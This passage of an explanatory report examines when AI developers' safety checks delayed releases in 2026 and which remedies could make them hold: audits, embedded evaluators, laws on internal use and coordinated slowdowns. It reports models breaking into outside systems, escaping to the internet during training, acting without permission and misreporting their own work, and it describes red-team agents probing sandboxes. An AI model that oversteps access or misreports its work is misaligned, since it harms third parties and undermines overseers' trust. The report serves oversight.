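The threat of legal action could extend to some of what happens before release. In the S-1, Anthropic warns that people might sue it over harm its models cause. NDTV reports that the filing also describes an early version of a model breaking into another organisation's system during a test and accessing someone's personal data. That person was not a customer and had never agreed to take part in an evaluation.

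Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes increasing the penalties by giving governments the power to block dangerous deployments and to impose fines tied to a developer's global annual revenue, with larger fines for repeated violations. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a fine of 1% of annual revenue would be about $680 million, more than the cost of the four-week delay in the earlier example. The penalties would also apply to Anthropic's large competitors, which would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. The proposal suggests that Anthropic does not expect customers and existing law to give developers enough incentive to be careful.

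Incidents may be the strongest commercial argument for oversight, because they use up the time the developer was trying to save. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. It warns investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

Whether a check saves time overall depends on how common incidents are. If a check adds three days to each of four releases a year, it takes 12 days in total. If an incident would stop work for 40 days, the check makes up for that time only if it reduces the yearly chance of an incident by at least 30 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible after a summer like that of 2026. After two quiet years, a manager could conclude from the same calculation that the check was a waste of time, even if it had prevented incidents.

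The commercial case is also weakest for the worst harms. A company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage its model does to others, and it may lose nothing if nobody traces the harm to it. A reputation for safety can be valuable, but The State of AI argues that for years Anthropic gained commercially from warning about AI while building it faster. Customers and investors can hear a warning more easily than they can tell whether a company finished its interpretability work before a release.

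## When have the checks delayed a release, and when were they cut short?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped or delayed work for safety reasons in 2026. Most of these interruptions affected training, testing or internal use, and only a few delayed a release.

| What stopped | What prompted it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to OpenAI's long-running model (disclosed in July) | Monitoring of limited internal use | Unknown |
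| Changes to Anthropic's training environments (April) | A backlog of unchecked environments | About a month |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release (summer) | The Hugging Face attack, then a finding about Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments (summer) | Break-ins during evaluations | Several weeks |
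| A Meta Muse model (by September) | Safety and security concerns | Unknown |
| Most work with OpenAI's most capable models (September) | An agent that reached the internet during training | 11 days |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Planned alignment tests | Permanently |
| Live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations (October) | Unintended actions on real websites | Open-ended |
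| Training of Anthropic's next model (November) | No specific incident | At least six weeks |

### Stops after something had gone wrong

OpenAI suspended access to its long-running model because it was monitoring the few staff who used it. When OpenAI disclosed the suspension on 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks. Before restoring access, the company replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and a stricter reviewer might have rated that as more severe. The first version of the safeguards also interrupted staff more than necessary. The suspension did not delay any customers because the model was only in internal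 use.

The summer pause was much larger. As soon as OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. On 7 August the company also concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which its policy requires extra safeguards even during development. A planned test of Astra's capabilities probably lengthened the pause.

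The main pause, which covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If that hold began when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, it lasted about five and a half weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. But Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

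OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release; the model came out in early September. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's extra checks would sometimes pause or stop legitimate work.

The September pause was shorter but covered more. It began after a research model reached the internet during training. A person was looking at the evidence within minutes of the alert, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. In August the company had told its teams to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they could quickly establish that the alert was false. The team may have had reasons to let this run continue while it investigated, but responding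 to the alert now took longer than detecting the problem.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

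Outsiders learned that training had resumed only when OpenAI announced it on 23 October, more than three weeks after the restart. The models now had no internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its condition for resuming training.

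Anthropic's pauses in the summer and autumn mainly affected research and testing. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments after discovering that its models had broken into real systems. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in October the company cut live internet access in all internal evaluations. By then it had found models submitting real forms, running commands on a university's server and querying paid public data without paying. Some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

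Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Cutting the connection prevents similar accidents but probably makes the tests less realistic. If a model can reach only copies of websites, its developer learns less about how it would treat real ones, and the model may recognise the test more easily.

Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, before it knew about any of the break-ins. If each engineer cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), the total would be $150 million a year, which is less than a day's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. The larger loss is the product work they would have done instead, which outsiders can't estimate.

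### The model that failed its tests

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a planned check stopping a release. OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reports that the company dropped the release on 28 September because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing.

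GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it was more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

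Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI had reduced what it calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task gets hard. But a model that gives up less easily may also be less likely to stop at a restriction, as OpenAI had already seen with its long-running model. The improvement made GPT-6.1 Astra more useful but may also have contributed to its failure. Customers who compared only the models' finished work would probably have preferred it to GPT-6 Astra.

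The researchers who objected did not necessarily have the final say. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for severe risks. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by August 2026. Whoever made the decision in this case gave up a better product during a close race with Anthropic.

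OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra rather than repairing it, and released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents the new model as a stronger competitor to Anthropic's best Fable model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra.

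It is harder to tell how much safer the replacement was. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, which sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or the tests may have measured something different. Without a published pass mark, an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed comfortably, only just passed, or faced a lower standard.

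Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also did little to interrupt OpenAI's other releases. The company had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), and it released the related GPT-6.1 Sol within days of the decision. This could be how a good check should work, since a fault in one model is no reason to hold back another that passes. But the two 6.1 models were presumably closely related, so the case for releasing GPT-6.1 Sol depended on tests that could show it did not share Astra's faults.

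The timing may have helped the researchers. OpenAI had disclosed the September escape, which involved a different model, three days before the decision, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it. A company under that much scrutiny has an unusually strong reason to listen to its testers, so the same scores might not have stopped a release at a time when it was being watched less closely.

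### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei said that no specific incident or security concern prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Amodei could extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

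Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It plans to use the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that better protect its models' weights from theft. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" without giving a figure.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models. Its retired alignment goal set no fixed deadline for auditing a model already in internal use. Two weeks may be too short for a difficult audit, but staff who need the time can cite the 14-day wait.

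Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could lose six weeks in a year and still advance about 77% faster than before, since 46 weeks of work would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. This comparison is rough, because METR's estimate covers only one kind of task and a pretraining delay doesn't stop all research. Still, the delay gives the safety teams six more weeks without slowing the company to its 2025 pace.

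### Reports of shortened tests

Companies usually announce their own pauses, while accounts of rushed tests tend to come from staff and outside testers. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week, and that some staff had felt pressured to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

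In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. AiNews reported that month that OpenAI was updating its models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up without losing depth, alongside detailed work by experts.

OpenAI's reply is reasonable for tests that software can run and score. A developer with enough computing power can run ten thousand fixed tasks in a night, which may give better results than weeks of work by hand. But automation helps less when a person has to work out why a model did something strange, or when outside testers can use the model only a limited number of times a day. To judge the reply, an outsider would need to know which tests had become faster and which the company had dropped or shortened.

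That month OpenAI also revised its *Preparedness Framework* to let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. The clause gave managers who wanted to relax a safeguard a rule to cite, though it did not itself shorten any test.

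The evidence from 2026 is less specific. In July, testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks, but they did not publicly link their complaints to a specific model, so nobody can check whether more time would have changed a release decision. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks even a full-length test just before release would come too late for some harms, because a misaligned model can do damage during training or internal evaluations. To catch those harms, a developer would have to test during training, when there may be no launch date to postpone.

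### What the public cases leave out

Among the stops in the table, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the only clear example of a planned test preventing a model's intended release. Zeff calls it a rare case. OpenAI's other large stops followed real escapes, as did Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations. This suggests that companies find it easier to stop after something has gone wrong than after a worrying test result.

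A pause triggered by an incident can begin only after someone notices the incident. One of Anthropic's models broke into another organisation's system in January, but the company did not find out until August. By the time such a pause begins, someone outside the company may already have been harmed.

However, the public record probably understates how often planned checks work. A victim such as Hugging Face can make an incident public, but a company doesn't have to disclose that a failed test led to a week of extra training before launch. Even the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra first became public through the Wall Street Journal. If a developer fixes most of what its tests find without announcing it, outsiders will see a successful release and may wrongly conclude that the tests did nothing.

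Companies may also stay silent about failures, and outsiders might then assume there were none. Google's Gemini AI broke into three companies' systems in May, but Google disclosed this in September, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Announcing a delay can also benefit a company. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced one, WPXI reports, although a single day's price can move for many reasons. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay of Meta's Muse model in September, ETV Bharat reported, while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. KTVU notes that a Muse model had broken into another company during a badly configured test in August. The delay may have been a response to that incident or the result of a planned check. Meta's stated reason,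 safety and security, fits either explanation.

Counting the releases that checks have stopped would be misleading even if companies disclosed all of them. Suppose two developers each build ten models and shelve one. The first had one unsafe model and caught it, while the second had five and missed four. Their counts would be the same, and an outsider could tell them apart only by knowing whether the nine models each developer released were safe.

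Early evidence is mixed on whether delaying GPT-6 Astra made it safer. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But Mint reports that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software that other organisations depend on. The two tests put the models in different situations, so both results could be accurate. OpenAI could have been right to release GPT-6 Astra, but its own test did not cover the kind of attack that AISI found.

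## What could make the checks hold under pressure?

For a test to stop a release, as OpenAI's tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, someone has to know about the problem, someone with authority has to act on it, and the company has to accept the cost of waiting. Commercial pressure can interfere at any of these points. A useful remedy should therefore change who knows, who decides or what a delay costs. Most of the remedies that developers and governments have tried so far change only who knows:

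| Remedy | Who knows | Who decides | What a delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety goals | The public sees the target and the company's own verdict | No change | No change for releases, though neglected safety work becomes embarrassing |
| Internal audit | The board hears from people outside the management chain | The same directors, with better information | No change |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders see internal evidence and publish some of it | No change | A critical report could make it costlier not to wait |
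| Current laws on internal use | Regulators receive summaries, mostly in confidence | Little change | Little change, though rivals face similar duties |
| Coordination on pace | Depends on the agreement | Companies or governments jointly | Less, if rivals wait too |

### Public goals

Anthropic calls its Frontier Safety Roadmap a "forcing function" for work that needs several departments. By 19 October 2026, seven goals or planned goals had reached an outcome:

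| Outcome | Goals |
|---|---|
| Met | Choosing and starting two ambitious security projects; a report on data retention; a policy framework for governments; an automated system for testing safeguards |
| Postponed, then broadly met | First results from the security projects |
| Dropped | A follow-up goal on data retention |
| Retired | Upholding Claude's Constitution |

Five more goals were still open, two of which Anthropic had added that day.

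This is a fairly good record, but Anthropic assessed all the results itself. In one security project, for example, it built prototypes of a highly secure research environment but did not focus on the physical security the environment would need. Anthropic considers the substance of that goal broadly achieved, though a stricter judge might have called it half done.

Each of the four goals in the top row ended in a document, a decision to start work or a test result, and none required Anthropic to hold back a model. The Constitution goal required the company to hold back any significantly more capable model until it had finished an alignment assessment. Anthropic gave other reasons for retiring that goal, and one case is weak evidence, but it was the goal most likely to conflict with a release date. A public target makes it more embarrassing to neglect safety work, but it doesn't reduce what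 the company loses by delaying a product.

A promise still has some value even if the company that made it can also grade it and cancel it. Because Anthropic logs its changes, outsiders can count them, and employees who disagree with a cancellation can cite the log. But the log helps only if somebody objects. When Anthropic dropped the follow-up goal on data retention in May, it explained that other internal processes would move the work forward well enough, and outsiders cannot see those processes.

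Goals would probably be more binding if the company tied them to events instead of dates. For example, a new Anthropic rule requires a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model in research on future models. A dated goal slips if the work runs late, but this kind of rule delays the research until the wait is over.

### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors can take warnings to the board without going through the employees who filter them. They work for the company and check whether its controls function, but they report to the board instead of to the managers who run the controls. The profession dates from the 1930s and is now standard in publicly traded companies, finance and government.

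Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that independent checks at AI developers went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover how the companies are run. They divide the design of an audit function into four choices: what it examines, who does the work, how often audits happen, and what the auditors may see.

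An audit can examine the model, the systems around it or the company's decision-making. Before the Hugging Face attack, an audit of OpenAI's models might have checked whether the cyber evaluations measured their abilities correctly. An audit of the surrounding systems would have checked whether monitors were reading those evaluations. An audit of decision-making would have examined whether the June alert went to someone who could stop the test, and whether anyone had told the security team what colleagues saw in May.

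The last two audits would have examined something closer to what went wrong, and they are also cheaper. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of models as the most expensive and disruptive kind and the quickest to go out of date, since people keep finding new ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Lines of authority change less often, and an auditor can examine them without delaying a launch. But a company with good lines of authority could still have a dangerous model, so these audits can't replace an alignment assessment.

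A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination in which a chief audit executive on the staff brings in outside specialists. The executive can see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need, while the specialists provide scarce expertise and some independence.

Annual audits are common elsewhere but may be too infrequent for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so the arrangements an auditor examined in January might be several models out of date by December. They suggest auditing different subjects at different intervals. More frequent audits would take more time from safety staff, who may already be overloaded before a release.

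Auditors learn most from logs, test results and code, which are also the records most valuable to a thief. A company can limit the risk of theft by granting access in stages or for a fixed time, or by having auditors read the records in a sealed environment.

Random audits are well suited to catching errors that recur, such as wrongly dismissed warnings, though they rarely catch a single break-in. Suppose 5% of the warnings a developer dismissed were correct (an invented rate). An auditor who rechecked 60 dismissed warnings at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and could do this in a few days.

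The obvious weakness is that the company still pays the auditors. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who warned that real independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. The usual answer is that the auditors report to the board, so a manager who wants to suppress a finding has no authority to keep it from the directors. But if the directors are as keen on the release as the managers, they will approve it even when they know about the finding.

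Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already make someone responsible for checking how they manage severe risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Under the code, signatories can choose who does the checking.

Employees who aren't auditors also need a way to reach someone with authority. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, which makes a complaint harder to quietly ignore.

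But the law protects staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who comes across a worrying transcript may not qualify. Kwon and Casper add that such channels work only if an insider recognises the problem, understands why it matters to a regulator and accepts some risk to their career. A company could remove the limit on who is covered by opening its channel to everyone, at little cost.

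### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer and have nearly the same access as its employees. They can observe a model during training and question the people building it, while an ordinary outside tester may have to judge a nearly finished model from its answers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can read that information and publish their conclusions.

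METR has the deepest access so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

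Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of the August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute.

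Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI begins with four specific claims about attempts to subvert oversight. If Apollo publishes a verdict on each, readers will know what it examined and what it concluded. But the pilot might miss problems outside those claims, such as staff routinely dismissing alerts. Giving evaluators employee-like access is better for finding problems that nobody thought to list, although readers learn less about how thoroughly the evaluators examined any one area.

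How much evaluators can find depends heavily on what a developer chooses to show them. For example, Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes the chain of thought as a main source of evidence about whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Developers provide access to it voluntarily, and if one withdrew that access, evaluators could not properly interpret the model's scores.

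#### Who pays, and who else do they work for?

The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, has drawn the sharpest questions about independence. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to provoke dangerous behaviour in Anthropic's models, carry out alignment assessments and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

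Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September 2026. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wrote that no AI developer should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that an evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings.

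Accenture appears to fail the test on other business. Anthropic (2025) had earlier announced a joint business group with Accenture to sell its technology to large organisations, and about 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained on Claude. Even if Accenture's fee for evaluation is fixed, its consultants earn more when more companies buy Claude. A harsh report could reduce those sales without any action by Anthropic.

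Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent, though it thinks the funding should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. Its argument has some merit because independent funding is scarce. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit, while Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest an average of at least $400 million a year. A rule that excluded every evaluator funded by a developer might leave very few people to do the work.

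A shared fund would address part of this. If every large developer had to pay into it and a separate body chose the evaluators, a developer could not punish a critical evaluator by cancelling its contract. The fund would not address Accenture's other business with Anthropic. The only real solution to that is to use evaluators who do no other business with the developer.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but some critics still doubt its independence. The Straits Times names David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, among those who point to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. People who understand these systems well enough to evaluate them often know the people who build them, so it may be unrealistic to expect evaluators to have no ties. Evaluators should at least disclose their ties, and developers should not be the only ones who choose the evaluators.

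#### What may evaluators publish?

Shortly before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Protecting secrets can conflict with outside review, because a detail of how a company trained its model may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of a flaw. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on.

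For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote each company a private report. The companies had no editorial control over the public version, but they decided which non-public evidence it could disclose. These terms matter because a company could keep an alarming result from readers without editing the report's conclusions.

A company can also leave evidence out of its own report, in which case there is nothing to redact. When METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence and gave only summaries of the results. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. Reviewers with access to internal systems are more likely to notice such an omission, and they can now say publicly that they object to a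 redaction. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, and argues that Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

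He is right about the volume. Six people reading 300 transcripts a day between them would need more than 4,000 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched after its break-ins. They can only check whether Anthropic's own methods work, for example by simulating attacks. Six people could do that for the most dangerous activities, as long as they choose which ones to examine and report what they leave out. METR has promised to describe the limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

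According to Krell, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for an authority with legal powers over the bank. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but it cannot stop the release, and a report published a month after the launch can influence only what happens afterward.

### Legal duties on internal use

California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both address internal use directly, as does Europe's code less clearly. Kwon and Casper compared the rules as they stood in January 2026:

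| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators receive about internal use | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | The same | A high-level account of the company's safety process |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required throughout a model's life |
| Duty to register as a developer | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Not part of the comparison |
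| Independent check on the reports | None | None | Relies mainly on the company's own reporting |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both also require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. These developers must review those assessments when they decide to release a model or to "use it extensively internally".

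Neither law defines "extensively". A developer could give a model to 50 researchers who use it all day, or to 5,000 employees who use it once a week, and argue in either case that the use was not extensive. Kwon and Casper see a difficulty in setting the definition, because covering every experiment would burden ordinary research, but a loose definition would let a company classify its daily operations as research.

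Europe's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper read this as covering most internal deployment, and they doubt that the exemption for scientific research would apply to a model that speeds up commercial AI development. But under the code, a developer owes regulators a detailed report only when it places a model on the market. It might therefore never owe a report on a research model such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

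The rules are also written as if a model stays roughly the same between reports, but an internal model may get new training, tools and permissions every day. Each developer largely decides for itself which changes are big enough to disclose. Suppose a developer makes 40 changes in a quarter, and each raises the model's score on some measure of capability by 2%. No single change looks worth reporting, but together they more than double the score (1.02⁴⁰ ≈ 2.2). The next quarterly summary might show this, but only if the developer chose to measure it.

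The hardest gap to close is that regulators don't know what to ask for. They can see a public product, read complaints about it and test it themselves, but a model used only inside a company may leave no trace outside it. Registration in New York gives officials a list of developers but not of their models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators station inspectors at plants and give them live monitoring data.

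Even if a developer under pressure writes a reassuring summary and nobody checks it, these laws put a fixed statement in a regulator's files. If a company reports in June that monitors cover its risky evaluations and an incident in July shows that they didn't, officials can compare the two documents and ask who approved the first. The laws also apply to competitors, so a careful developer doesn't bear the burden of reporting alone. They would be much more effective if someone independent checked the summaries. The audits that Illinois plans to require from 2028 could provide part of that check, but a lot may happen inside these companies before then.

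Unlike these laws, two American measures from the autumn of 2026 create no legal duties. In September, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In October, the federal agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) issued voluntary practices for developers.

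Voluntary measures can still be useful because companies can adopt them within weeks and legislators can later copy the parts that worked. Anthropic intends to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence. But a voluntary pledge is weakest when a company is losing customers and a rival has a better model, which is when the company most needs restraint.

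### Slowing down together

The remedies above do not reduce competition between developers, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the leader cuts its precautions because a rival is close behind. If all the leading developers agreed to wait, none would lose ground to the others, so each would give up much less by finishing its checks.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for such a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. He thinks each company is responsible for safety and should not release a product it isn't confident in.

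Huang's rule is simple and needs no agreement between competitors. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model behind most of it was never going to be a product. It also assumes that a company will hold back a doubtful product while its rivals release theirs, which commercial pressure makes difficult. Nvidia also has an interest in the question, since developers that slow down may buy fewer chips.

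A better objection to coordination is that companies could cheat. A developer might announce a pause and keep training in private, or call a large training run an experiment. If its rivals suspected this, they would have a reason to cheat too. An agreement needs someone who can see what is running inside each company, which is one reason to solve the problems of embedded evaluation first. A developer's own register of research jobs, such as OpenAI's Control Room, could give inspectors a place to start if they could also look for work that isn't listed in it.

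Only governments can bind companies that refuse to join. Anthropic now thinks policymakers may need to target the speed of AI development directly, because AI that automates its own research could outpace laws or safety measures. It has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish options for doing so or explain why it decided not to.
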